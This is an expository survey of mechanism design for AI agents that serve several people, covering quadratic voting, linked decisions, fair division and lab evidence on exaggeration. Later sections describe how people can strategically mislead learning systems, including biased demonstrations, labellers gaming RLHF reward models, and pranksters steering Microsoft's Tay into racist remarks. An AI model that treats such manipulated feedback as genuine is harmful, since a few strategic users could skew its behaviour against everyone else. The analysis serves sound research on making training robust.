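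Under VCG payments, the buyer would pay the seller's value and the seller would receive the buyer's value, so an outsider would have to cover the difference, which averages $22. An agent that arranges a voluntary sale between its principals therefore has to find a subsidy or accept that some good deals won't happen.

### Why a quadratic price makes votes follow intensity

Under quadratic voting, a party can cast as many votes as it likes, but v votes cost v² units of money or a special voting currency.

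Suppose winning a yes-or-no decision is worth u to a party and each vote has the same small chance p of changing the result. The party's expected gain from v votes is

p × u × v − v²

This is largest at v = pu/2, where the cost of buying slightly more votes equals their benefit. A party that cares three times as much therefore casts three times as many votes, so the vote total is proportional to the sum of the parties' intensities. Other pricing rules don't have this property. If every vote cost the same, a party would buy either none or as many as it could afford. If v votes cost v³, a party that cared four times as much would cast only twice as many votes.

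When parties vote with a budget of voting currency instead of money, their votes show only how much they care about one decision relative to another. Suppose Ben has 25 units to spend on two decisions worth 4 and 3 to him. If votes on both are equally likely to matter, he does best by casting 4 votes on the first (16 units) and 3 on the second (9 units). Spending all 25 units on the first would give him only one more vote there, and he would lose all three on the second.

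The derivation assumes that all parties think their votes have the same chance of changing the outcome and that this chance doesn't depend on how many they cast. These assumptions are reasonable approximations in a large electorate, but not for two people who know each other. If Ben is sure that Ana will cast exactly three votes, he will cast slightly more than three if winning is worth the price and none if it isn't. Parties can also lower the quadratic price by cooperating. Ana pays 16 units to cast four votes alone on something only she cares about, but she and Ben pay 8 in total if they cast two each, and she can return the favour later.

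When voters pay the quadratic price in money, the proceeds are easier to return to them than under VCG. *One Man, One Bid* (2016) describes a scheme in which each voter receives the average of what the others paid. Voters can't raise their own refund by voting differently, because their votes don't affect what the others pay. The scheme balances its budget, leaves everyone better off than majority voting and becomes fully efficient as the number of voters grows. If neither option is the favourite beforehand, majority voting loses a larger fraction of the possible gains as the electorate grows.

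### Linking many decisions

An agent that serves the same principals for a long time can require a party to give up one decision in order to win another. *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences* (Engelmann and Grimm, 2008) analyses a small case. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about every decision. On each decision, getting its way is worth 2 to a party that cares strongly and 1 to a party that cares weakly, and both are equally likely. The agent would like to side with whoever cares more and toss a coin if they care equally. But if it just asks them, both will always claim to care strongly, and it will toss a coin every time.

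Now suppose the agent takes two decisions together and allows each party only one strong claim. If Ana cares strongly only about the first and Ben only about the second, each wins the decision they care about more and gets a utility of 2. If the agent had tossed a coin for each decision, each party would have got 1.5 on average.

Ben has no reason to make his strong claim on the decision he cares about less. If he thinks Ana is equally likely to make hers on either decision, making a strong claim instead of a weak one raises his chance of winning from one quarter to three quarters, and that increase is worth more where he has more at stake. If he cares equally about both decisions, he has to misreport one of them, which is why linking only two decisions doesn't recover the full gain.

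| How the agent decides | Each party's average payoff per decision |
|---|---|
| Separately, both always claiming to care strongly | 0.75 |
| Two at a time, one strong claim each | 0.813 |
| Four at a time, two strong claims each | 0.828 |
| With full knowledge of how much each cares | 0.875 |

Jackson and Sonnenschein turned this into a general method. A party's type is the set of utilities it has for one decision. If a party has a certain type with probability P, it must report that type in a share P of the K linked decisions. The agent then applies its preferred rule to each decision as if the reports were true. They prove that as K grows, the share of wrong decisions and the amount any coalition can gain by lying together both approach zero. A party that reports as truthfully as its budget allows also gets nearly its target utility, whatever the others do.

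The preferred rule has to be ex ante efficient. Suppose Ben could gain by swapping some of his reports, say by claiming type 1 whenever he was type 2 and the reverse. Because he has to report each type equally often, the others would face the same mix of reports as before and do equally well on average. The swap would then help Ben and harm nobody, which is impossible if the rule was already efficient. This step requires neither money nor a comparison between Ana's utility and Ben's.

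*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) shows that a bound in the original definition of approximate truthfulness was too tight, and that the theorem holds with a looser one. Linking also eases the Myerson-Satterthwaite problem. If the buyer and seller face many independent trades and must claim each of their five values in a fifth of them, they make the right trades in nearly all cases. *A note on linked bargaining* refines the method for two bargainers so that the remaining loss shrinks exponentially with the number of trades.

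The assumptions are harder to meet in a household or firm. The theorem requires decisions of the same form, utilities that add up, and types that are independent across decisions and between parties. But someone who cares strongly about the car this week will probably care about it next week too. The agent also has to know how often each party cares strongly. If it asks, as Engelmann and Grimm point out, each party will claim to care a lot about almost everything to get a larger budget. If it gives everyone the same budget, a party that cares strongly about three decisions out of four gets no more influence than one that cares strongly about two.

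### Throwing away part of each share

When the agent divides goods, it can charge a party by withholding some of them. The partial allocation mechanism of Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, starts from the Nash rule, with a threat point at which nobody gets anything. The agent works out the Nash allocation x, and then, for each party i, the Nash allocation x₋ᵢ that it would choose if i weren't there. Party i receives only a fraction fᵢ of everything in its Nash share, where

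fᵢ = (product of the others' utilities at x) / (product of the others' utilities at x₋ᵢ)

The agent discards the rest. The mechanism assumes that half of any bundle is worth half as much, so party i's final utility is fᵢ times its utility at x. That equals the product of all parties' utilities at x, divided by a number that i can't affect. Party i therefore wants the agent to maximise the product of i's true utility and the others' reported ones, which the agent does if i reports honestly. Cole and colleagues note that this is a form of VCG, since the discarded share is exactly a VCG payment when expressed in terms of the logarithms of the utilities.

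In the workshop and van example, each facility is available for 30 hours. Ana's utility is w^(2/3) × v^(1/3), and Ben's is now w^(1/3) × v^(2/3). Ben's new utility ranks bundles of hours as before, but makes half a bundle worth half as much. The Nash rule gives Ana 20 workshop hours and 10 van hours, and gives Ben 10 and 20, so each has a utility of 15.9. Ben could raise his to 16.1 by claiming to value both facilities equally, w^(1/2) × v^(1/2). Under partial allocation, each keeps 52.9% of their Nash share if both are honest, which gives Ben a utility of 8.40. The same lie would still increase the utility of his Nash share, but he would keep only 50.7% of that share, for a utility of 8.16.

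The fraction that a party keeps can't fall below a certain level. At a Nash allocation, no change can bring some parties percentage gains that add up to more than the others' percentage losses. Removing Ben costs him 100% of his utility, so the others' percentage gains can add up to at most 100%. If those gains are d₁, d₂ and so on, Ben's fraction is 1 / [(1 + d₁)(1 + d₂)…]. With a fixed total, the product is largest when all the gains are equal, so with n parties of equal weight

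fᵢ ≥ 1 / (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n − 1)

As n grows, this falls towards 1/e (about 0.368) but never below it. Cole and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what any strategy-proof rule can guarantee, which holds even if each party's utility is a weighted sum of the amounts it receives.

| Parties | Share of Nash utility that partial allocation guarantees | Most that any strategy-proof rule can guarantee |
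|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 44% | 67% |
| 10 | 39% | 55% |
| Very many | 37% | 50% |

The guarantee is impressive for a large group, but it doesn't help Ana and Ben much. If the agent asked them nothing and gave each of them 15 hours at each facility, each would have a utility of 15, compared with 8.40 under partial allocation. An equal split is also strategy-proof and guarantees two parties half of their Nash utility, though with n parties it guarantees only 1/n. For two people, partial allocation does better than an equal split only if they want very different things. If the exponents were 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 2/3 and 1/3, partial allocation would give each of them 15.7.

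Cole and colleagues offer a second mechanism for goods in high demand. Each party receives part of just one good, and the agent discards less as prices rise. The prices are those at which the parties, with one unit of play money each, would together buy exactly the available supply. Each party is guaranteed a fraction of its Nash utility, equal to the smallest ratio, over all goods, of a good's price to that price rounded up to a whole number. So if every price is above 9, each party gets at least 90% of its Nash utility. Cole and colleagues had in mind cases such as Czechoslovakia's privatisation in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms.

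Both mechanisms require goods that the agent can withhold from one party without affecting the others. M is a single outcome that Ana and Ben share, so the agent can't give Ben 60% of it and Ana all of it.

### What people do when stated intensity counts

Engelmann and Grimm tested linked decisions in the laboratory, in a study published as a journal article in 2012. The two subjects in each pair always disagreed about which version of a project to choose, and getting their own version was worth either 30 or 60 pence to each of them, with equal probability. Each subject said whether their preference was weak or strong. The stronger claim won, and a coin toss settled ties. They played 40 rounds.

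When subjects met a random partner each round and could claim whatever they liked, those with a weak preference admitted it only 7% of the time. Half of the subjects claimed a strong preference in every round. In another group, each subject could make at most 20 strong claims over the 40 rounds, and subjects admitted weak preferences 85.7% of the time. In the table, efficiency is 0% if the party with less at stake always wins and 100% if it never does, so coin tosses score 50%.

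| Treatment | Weak preferences reported honestly | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random partners, no budget | 7.0% | 52.4% |
| Same partner throughout, no budget | 11.6% | 55.0% |
| Same partner, true preferences revealed after each round | 5.6% | 52.4% |
| Subjects choose their partners, no budget | 30.9% | 62.1% |
| Random partners, budget of 20 strong claims | 85.7% | 87.2% |

Always claiming a strong preference raises a player's expected payoff by 28.6% if the partner is honest. If both players do it, each earns a seventh less than if both were honest. Repeated dealings did little to prevent exaggeration, even when partners could see each other's lies afterwards. This suggests that people who share an agent for years may not learn to be honest without a rule. The budget was imperfect too, because some subjects understated strong preferences for fear of running out of claims. The two random-partner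 treatments had only 24 subjects each, but the difference between them is very large.

A budget can work well even if people exaggerate within it. In *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict*, Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2009) gave each of 162 subjects six votes to distribute over two, three or six issues. Opponents disagreed on every issue, and whoever put more votes on an issue won it. Each subject's values for the issues always added up to 600 euro cents, and subjects played 50 rounds against changing opponents.

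With two issues, the best strategy is to put all six votes on the one you care about more, however small the difference. Suppose you value the issues at 350 and 250 cents, and your opponent is equally likely to put all six votes on either. A roughly proportional split of four and two earns 300 cents on average, while putting all six on the first issue earns 325. Subjects learned this quickly, choosing the best strategy 40% of the time in the first round and almost 90% in the last.

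The subjects still achieved 80% of the possible improvement over coin tosses with two issues, 87% with three and 90% with six. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer attribute this to subjects almost never putting fewer votes on an issue they valued more. In simulations, random votes that respected this order achieved 71% to 75%. If subjects had instead ranked the issues honestly and each issue had gone to whoever ranked it higher, they would have achieved 93% with six issues, more than they did by voting. An agent that decides many things at once may therefore need only each party's ranking of them, at least when values are as evenly spread as in this experiment.

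The adjusted winner procedure of Steven Brams and Alan Taylor also uses a budget, but it leaves more room for a well-informed liar. Two parties each divide 100 points among the goods, and each good goes first to whoever gave it more points. The party with the higher total then hands over goods, or part of one, until both totals are equal. Suppose Ana gives the workshop 70 points and the van 30, while Ben's honest points are 40 and 60. She gets ten elevenths of the workshop, he gets the rest of it and the van, and each ends up with 63.6 points. If Ben knows her report, he can claim 69 and 31. He still wins the van, but his initial total is now only 31 to her 70, so she has to hand over 28% of the workshop. By their true values, he gets 71.2 and she gets 50.4. If he misjudges her report slightly and claims 71 and 29, he loses the van and ends up with only 28.4.

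Daniel and Parco (2005) tested this procedure experimentally in *Fair, Efficient and Envy-Free Bargaining*. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer cite the study as evidence that people don't always reveal their preferences truthfully in fair division, although the procedure's claims to fairness assume they do. Paying people to be honest may not change this. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* quotes an earlier finding that no size of bonus could affordably overcome bargainers' urge to misstate their values.

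The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Harvard Business School, where about 900 second-year students compete for some 9,000 places in elective courses. Students submit rankings, and a computer picks one course at a time for each of them, in a random order that it reverses after every round. The rankings don't show how strongly a student prefers one course to another, but a student can still exaggerate by ranking a popular course too high. Suppose Ana and Ben each need two of four courses with one place each. Ana ranks them a, b, c, d, Ben ranks them b, c, d, a, and Ana picks first. If both are honest, she gets a and d. If she ranks b first instead, she gets both b and a, because Ben ranks a last.

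Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, compared the rankings that students submitted for 2005–06 with an earlier survey of their preferences. Assuming the survey answers were honest, 82.2% of students submitted rankings consistent with this kind of strategy. The students were right to play strategically, given what the others were doing, but this left them worse off as a group. The table compares the actual results with simulations of two alternatives. A student who got their ten favourite courses would have an average rank of 5.5.

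| Rule and behaviour | Students who got their favourite course | Average rank of courses received |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, if everyone had been honest | 83% | 7.76 |
| Draft, with actual strategic rankings | 60% | 8.35 |
| Random serial dictatorship, honest | 47% | 8.94 |

Strategic rankings clearly harmed nearly half of the students and clearly helped only 5%. A student who ranks a favourite low to save an early pick may find that the favourite is full, and nobody can make up for this by ranking a favourite higher than first. Afterwards, 84% of students could have gained from exchanges that hurt no one.

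Random serial dictatorship is strategy-proof, meaning that students cannot gain by lying, but it does worse than the draft, even with all the draft's manipulation. The computer draws an order once, and each student in turn picks all ten courses before the next one chooses. Students early in the order fill their last places with courses they barely want, which may be the favourites of students later in the order. In the published 2012 article, Budish and Cantillon also design a new draft that keeps the turn-taking but reduces the harm from strategic play.

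## AI systems that learn from several people at once

So far, Ana and Ben have mostly reported their utilities directly. Many AI systems instead infer what people want from their actions or from their choices between pairs of answers. People who know this can act or answer strategically. Research on this strategic behaviour consists mostly of theorems about simplified models, with a few small simulations. None of the studies below measures whether users of a deployed system mislead it.

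### Learning from what people do

In an assistance game, an agent tries to maximise a person's reward but has to learn what the person values from their behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people. It mainly analyses a two-stage version, in which each person first performs a task that demonstrates what they value, and the agent then infers everyone's rewards and acts to maximise their sum. A single person and the agent have the same goal, but when there are several people, each may want the agent to overestimate how much they care.

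Gibbard's theorem applies here because a demonstration works like a ballot. Each person chooses from a finite number of possible demonstrations, and the agent's rule turns each combination into an action or a lottery over actions. If each person always has a demonstration that is best whatever the others do, the rule must be a mixture of rules that one person controls and rules with only two possible outcomes.

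Common learning methods are easy to manipulate. Suppose a household robot has 40 minutes to divide between the garden and the kitchen, and it copies the average of the demonstrations it has seen. Ana demonstrates 10 minutes in the garden, and Ben wants the robot to spend 24 there. If he demonstrates 24 minutes, the robot spends 17, but if he demonstrates 38, it spends 24. With N people, a liar who wants the average to be t should demonstrate N × t minus the sum of the others' demonstrations, or as close to that as possible. Fickinger and colleagues prove that for a widely used family of methods, a computer can find the best such lie quickly even in complicated tasks, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect the agent.

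An earlier draft, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, tests this in a simulation with two people on a grid of 30 squares. The second person did best by demonstrating her preferred path when the first person had similar preferences, but she did better by demonstrating a misleading path when the first person cared about something else.

### When a misleading demonstration has a cost

People often have to live with the results of what they demonstrate. If Ben spends 38 minutes in the garden to influence the robot, he loses 14 minutes that he would rather have spent in the kitchen. The budgets and payments in the last section also make people give something up to exaggerate, but someone has to impose them, while Ben's loss comes from the demonstration itself.

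Fickinger and colleagues call a rule "collegial" if people earn a large enough part of their rewards through their own actions. Let Rᵢ be person i's reward, τᵢ that person's demonstration, τ₋ᵢ the others' demonstrations and g the agent's rule. Person i then maximises

β × Rᵢ(τᵢ) + expected value of Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))

The number β measures how much the person cares about the direct results of the demonstration, compared with what the agent does afterwards. When β is 0, the demonstration is only a message, and Gibbard's theorem applies in full.

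Suppose rewards run from 0 to M, and nobody's favourite action is less than γ better than their next best. A misleading demonstration then costs at least βγ and can gain at most M through the agent's choice. So if

β > M / γ

lying never pays, whatever rule the agent uses. In the original table, Ana's favourite is 0.4 better than her second choice and Ben's is 0.3 better than his. If each of them first carries out an option alone, both will choose honestly as long as β is above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The result of their own choice must therefore matter to them more than three times as much as the result of the agent's.

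The bound is correct for a single choice with a unique best action, but Fickinger and colleagues state it more generally. In a task with many steps, the agent's behaviour can be worth up to M at every step, while a small deviation in the demonstration may reduce the demonstrator's utility by only γ in total. The necessary β therefore grows with the number of steps. Someone with two equally good best actions can also choose between them strategically without losing any utility.

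Smaller values of β still help. Suppose three people each carry out one of three options, and the agent then picks the most popular, breaking ties at random. Each person's utilities add up to 1. Abandoning your favourite can benefit you only if one of the other two people has chosen your second choice and the other has chosen your third. Honesty then leads to a three-way tie worth 1/3 on average, while switching to your second choice makes it win. If β is 0, switching is better whenever your second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true for a third of all possible utilities. If β is 1, switching is better for only a ninth of them. For example, someone who values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gets 0.4 from switching and 0.33 from honesty when β is 0, but 0.8 from switching and 0.83 from honesty when β is 1.

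In a simulation of two people on a grid, one was always honest and the other was strategic. The strategic person began to demonstrate honestly when β was above 100, and the robot's path then gave the two a much higher total reward. The threshold of 100 isn't comparable with the bound, because the strategic person in the simulation tried to get the average demonstration close to a target instead of maximising reward directly.

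The *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* draft relates a person's loss from misleading the agent to the number of demonstrations. The agent watches each person T times, records the option that person chose most often, and then makes one choice by majority. To change his record, Ben has to mislead the agent at least half the time, so he loses at least 0.3 × T/2. If T is at least 7, this loss exceeds the most he could gain, which is 1. If the agent goes on to make 100 such choices, his possible gain is 100 times larger, and T must be about 667 for the same guarantee. People therefore have plenty of reason to mislead an assistant that watches them for a week and then acts for them for years.

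Fickinger and colleagues mention one deployed system, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters got it to make racist remarks in less than a day. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages would have had consequences for the sender. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### What honest demonstrations leave out

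Even honest demonstrations may reveal only each person's favourite. Ana would demonstrate X and Ben would demonstrate Y, so the agent would never learn that both would be fairly happy with M. The *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* draft shows that this can keep the agent from choosing the best option no matter how long it watches, a problem that doesn't arise with a single person.

To learn more, Fickinger and colleagues propose that the agent let people take turns choosing an action, and carry out each person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. Since people prefer to get their rewards early, they choose their favourite first, then their second choice, and so on. An action gets 1 point from each person who chooses it first, 1/2 from each who chooses it second, 1/3 from each who chooses it third, and so on. After each round, the agent has a small chance of stopping and picking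 an action at random. If it never stops early, it ends by drawing an action with probability proportional to its points.

They prove that with m actions, this method's average total utility is at least the best possible total divided by a constant times √(m log m). The guarantee is weak. Ana and Ben's rankings would give X and Y 1.33 points each, M 1 point and S 0.5. Allowing for the chance that the agent stops early, M would win only about a quarter of the time, and Ana and Ben would each get about 0.49. Random dictatorship would give Ana 0.6 and Ben 0.55.

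### Averaging people's preference vectors

Another way to learn from a group is to build a model of each person and then average the models. Researchers proposed this in 2018 for the Moral Machine, an online study that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Each person's model is a preference vector, a list of weights for features such as the number of people saved and their ages. The car would use the average vector to score the possible outcomes and choose the highest-scoring one.

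In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse a case with a majority and a minority, where everyone within a group has the same preferences. The groups report their preferences as vectors of length 1, so only the directions matter. If the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, groups whose vectors are φ degrees apart agree on (180 − φ)/180 of comparisons. Groups 90 degrees apart agree half the time, and groups 150 degrees apart agree one time in six.

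Averaging gives the minority less than its proportional share even when everyone is honest, and the shortfall grows with the disagreement. The table shows the model's results for two sizes of minority.

| Angle between the groups | Minority's share of people | Disputes it wins if all are honest | Disputes it wins in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| 90° | 40% | 37% | 0% |
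| 150° | 25% | 9% | 0% |
| 150° | 40% | 26% | no equilibrium |
| 170° | 25% | 3% | no equilibrium |
| 170° | 40% | 11% | no equilibrium |

The last column assumes that both groups report strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that aligns the average exactly with its own preferred direction. In any equilibrium the majority therefore wins every dispute, since otherwise it would change its report.

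Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the population and the two groups' preference vectors are at 90 degrees. If both groups report honestly, the average points 34 degrees away from the majority's true vector. If the majority instead tilts its report 42 degrees away from the minority, the components perpendicular to the majority's true vector cancel, because 0.6 × sin 42° is about 0.4. The average then points in the majority's preferred direction. The minority can't do better than its honest report, because that report is already at right angles to the average.

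If α is the minority's share, an equilibrium without random reports exists only when the angle between the groups is less than

180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α))

For a minority of 40%, the limit is 138 degrees. Above that limit, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, so the model doesn't predict what the car would do.

These results are theorems and calculations, and Feffer and colleagues didn't test how participants in the Moral Machine would behave. They assume that people can report their vectors directly, whereas the Moral Machine inferred preferences from choices. They also argue informally that group members needn't coordinate their lies, as long as each knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. This argument is less plausible for millions of strangers than for two factions on a committee.

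Another rule takes the median of each weight separately. Nobody can gain by lying under it, but in the paper's model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship is also strategy-proof and gives the minority its proportional share on average.

### Strategic answers in human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People called labellers compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward function to their choices, and training adjusts the model to produce answers with high rewards. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who choose strategically to influence the model. The paper contains theorems and no experiments.

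In one model, each of k labellers compares n pairs of answers. A labeller's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of d known features. The labeller usually picks the answer with the higher reward, and does so more often when the gap between the two rewards is larger. With a gap of 1, the labeller picks the better answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of 0.1, only 52% of the time. A strategic labeller answers as if its weights were different. The aim of training is to maximise the labellers' average reward.

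Suppose Ben cares only about brevity and Ana only about thoroughness. One answer scores 0.5 on both, and another scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on thoroughness. If both people are honest, the first answer wins because it has the higher total reward, 1 against 0.75. If Ben gives feedback as though he disliked thoroughness as much as he likes brevity, his estimated reward for the first answer falls to 0, and the second wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The lie raises his true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers Ana's from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the worst-off labeller's reward.

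A single labeller can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten labellers each value one answer at 0.1 and another at 0, while Ben values the first at 0 and the second at 0.01. The second answer is full of exclamation marks, which nobody cares about. If Ben labels as though he loved exclamation marks, the developer will estimate his reward for the second answer at just over 1, slightly more than the ten others' total for the first. The second answer then wins, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.01. That remaining total is just Ben's real gain, so it can be arbitrarily close to zero.

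This extreme result depends on the labellers' rewards having no common scale. If the developer range-normalised each labeller's rewards over the two answers, the first answer would win by ten to one whatever Ben claimed about exclamation marks. Without normalisation, he can exaggerate by answering more consistently than he would if he followed his weak preference. The fitted model can't distinguish this from a strong preference.

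Normalisation doesn't make the method strategy-proof, however. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no strategy-proof RLHF method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has. They turn each voting problem into a training problem with one feature per option, so that Gibbard's theorem applies, and then use a case like the earlier one in which 1,000 voters had the same second choice. Random dictatorship achieves 1/k whenever no reward is negative, so in those cases it has the best guarantee a strategy-proof method can have.

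### A median instead of a sum

Some researchers have adapted VCG payments to RLHF, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical for many applications. They instead restrict the problem by assuming that training can set the average level of each feature independently, for instance making answers briefer without making them less thorough. The achievable combinations therefore form a box, so the best policy depends only on whether each feature's combined weight is positive or negative.

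Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works in four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's answers, using maximum likelihood (the MLE in the name).
2. Work out a range of weights that could plausibly have produced those answers.
3. For each feature, find the medians that are possible if every labeller's weights lie within their range.
4. Choose the policy that does best if the least favourable of these medians is correct.

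If the estimates were perfect, each feature would in effect go to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of it. Ben couldn't gain by exaggerating, since a median doesn't depend on how extreme the values on either side of it are. With limited data, estimation errors can make a weight near zero appear to have the wrong sign, which leaves some room for profitable lies. With high probability, the gain from lying is at most about

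constant × κ × √(d / n)

where κ is lower when the labeller's comparisons cover the possible policies well. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the limit if coverage stays the same. A labeller can't change κ, because it depends on which pairs the developer asks about and not on the answers.

The welfare guarantee is that, if labellers are honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the sum of two terms. With k labellers who each make n comparisons, the first term shrinks like √(d/k) and the second grows like k × √(d/n). A developer who recruits ten times as many labellers therefore needs about a hundred times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term from growing.

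The proof of the first term also assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of labellers grows, which is true when opinions are spread symmetrically. This can fail when a minority cares more strongly than the majority. Suppose 60% of labellers weight a feature at 0.1 and 40% weight it at −1. The average is −0.34, so the best policy is to have as little of the feature as possible. But the median is 0.1, so the algorithm aims for as much as possible, however many labellers there are. The median prevents exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, as in the analysis by Feffer and colleagues.

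The box assumption is also hard to satisfy for language models, because making an answer more thorough often makes it less brief. The assumption rules out such a trade-off, and Ben's earlier lie worked because the two available answers forced one.

### Misleading one's own agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that people may lie even to an agent that works only for them, when that agent deals with other people's agents. In the paper's model, each user reports some private information, such as costs, to a learning agent, and the agents then play the same game many times. Each agent uses a regret-minimising algorithm, which in the long run does about as well as the best single action it could have repeated throughout.

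Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of $100 minus the total number of units they produce. Each unit costs either firm $50 to make. The firms' agents learn how much to produce from the costs that the firms report.

| Reported costs (first, second) | Units produced | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50, $50 | 16.7, 16.7 | $66.67 | $278, $278 |
| $37.50, $50 | 25, 12.5 | $62.50 | $313, $156 |
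| $40, $40 | 20, 20 | $60 | $200, $200 |

When the first firm understates its cost, its agent produces more than seems profitable at first. The other agent learns that the market is crowded and cuts production, and the first firm gains more from that cut than it loses by overproducing. The firm could get the same advantage by committing to a high output before its rival chose. When both firms understate their costs, they reach the equilibrium in the last row, where customers pay less and both firms earn less than if they had been honest.

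Lying sometimes leaves both users as well off as honesty would, or better off. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in games with one clear equilibrium, a user who would benefit from committing first can gain by misreporting. In one of their examples, both users end up better off than with honest reports. In a class of two-player games that resemble matching pennies, where one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ, each user can gain by lying if the other is honest. If both lie and reach an equilibrium, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

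These theorems describe what happens after very many rounds. Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated two learning agents in a version of matching pennies for 50,000 rounds. The agents kept changing their behaviour, but the overall frequencies of their choices were close to the predicted equilibrium.

Online advertising, where companies often bid through automated agents, helped motivate this work. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. This is the VCG mechanism for a single item, so someone who bids in person can't gain by lying about what the item is worth. But in a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan show that users of learning agents can gain by misreporting their values when the auction is repeated. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid and people normally bid less than their true value, users do better by telling their agents the truth.

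## Testing a complete rule before use

A designer who has chosen a menu, a way to combine reports and a threat point still has to find out how they work together. A test starts from the outcome when everybody is honest and nobody tampers with anything, and then changes the inputs:

1. List every input that a party can influence. Besides the menu, the reports and the threat point, these may include a reference set, the probabilities behind an average or variance, and the list of parties itself.
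2. Delete each option in turn, then copy each one, then add options that are terrible or wonderful for one party.
3. Multiply one party's report by ten, then change its shape one rating at a time.
4. Raise and lower each party's fallback.
5. Search for each party's best false report.
6. Repeat the tests with two tactics at once.

After each change, the tester records both the effective weights and what each party gets by its true utilities.

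Designers can easily forget to check the list of parties. If Ben signs up twice, once as himself and once through his company, the range-normalised totals become 1.2 for X, 2.0 for M and 2.2 for Y, so Y wins. Under the Nash rule, his second account lowers Ana's payoff from 0.6 to 0.51 and raises his own from 0.7 to 0.77. Random-dictator normalisation is also affected by a duplicate party, as *best utility normalisation method to date* notes.

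The next table shows the deletion test for two rules. S remains the threat point even when it is off the menu.

| Deleted option | Ana's weight divided by Ben's, range-normalised sum | Choice, range-normalised sum | Payoffs, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | M | 0.64, 0.64 |
| X | 1.67 | M | 0.48, 0.79 |
| Y | 0.7 | M | 0.73, 0.51 |
| S | 1.13 | M | 0.64, 0.64 |

Deletions change the weights in the range-normalised sum, but looking only at the choices would miss this, because M's lead is large enough for it to win each time. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives Y no probability when the menu is full, yet Ana gains 0.09 if she can get Y removed.

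The tester should repeat the clone test whenever a new party joins. *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* defines clones using only the utility functions with some weight in the decision, so two options can stop being clones when another party joins.

### Measuring how badly a rule fails

Most rules will fail some part of the test, so the designer needs to know how much a lie can gain. A rule is ε-strategy-proof if no false report ever raises a party's utility by more than ε:

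uᵢ(f(uᵢ′, u₋ᵢ)) − uᵢ(f(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ)) ≤ ε for every i, uᵢ, uᵢ′ and u₋ᵢ

The smallest such ε is the most a party can gain by lying. It means little unless utilities have a fixed unit, so *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2015) restricts them to values between 0 and 1. An ε of 0.1 then means a party can gain at most a tenth of the difference between its best and worst options by lying.

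The incentive ratio is the largest possible value of

uᵢ(f(uᵢ′, u₋ᵢ)) / uᵢ(f(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ))

which is the payoff from lying divided by the payoff from telling the truth. A strategy-proof rule has a ratio of 1. If honesty brings nothing and a lie brings something, the ratio is infinite. This measure depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to all of Ben's utilities would leave his preferences unchanged, but would reduce the ratio for his move from M to Y from 1/0.7 = 1.43 to 11/10.7 = 1.03. Measuring gains from the threat point avoids this problem.

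For Ben under the range-normalised sum, both measures depend on which cases the tester considers.

| Cases considered | Largest gain from lying | Incentive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's and Ben's actual utilities | 0.3 | 1.43 |
| Ben's actual utilities, any report by Ana | 0.9 | 10 |
| Any utilities for Ben, any report by Ana | approaches 1 | no limit |

The gain of 0.9 arises, for example, when Ana reports 1 for X, 0.3 for M, 0.05 for Y and 0 for S. If Ben is honest, X wins with 1.1, against 1.05 for Y and 1.0 for M, and he gets 0.1. If he lowers his rating of X to 0, Y wins and he gets 1. The same lie works for any true rating x Ben has for X, as long as Ana rates Y between 0 and x and rates M low enough. It raises his payoff from x to 1, so as x approaches 0, the gain approaches 1 and the ratio of the two payoffs grows without limit. Range normalisation therefore offers no protection by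 the worst-case standard.

The Nash rule does much better because it guarantees each of two parties at least half of its largest possible gain, so Ben's incentive ratio can't exceed 2. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) proves that the limit is still 2 for any number of parties dividing a budget among projects, if their utilities are concave and never negative. The result also covers lotteries over a menu, because a lottery divides a total probability of 1 among the options. Since utilities can't be negative, no party may claim that an option is worse than the threat point.

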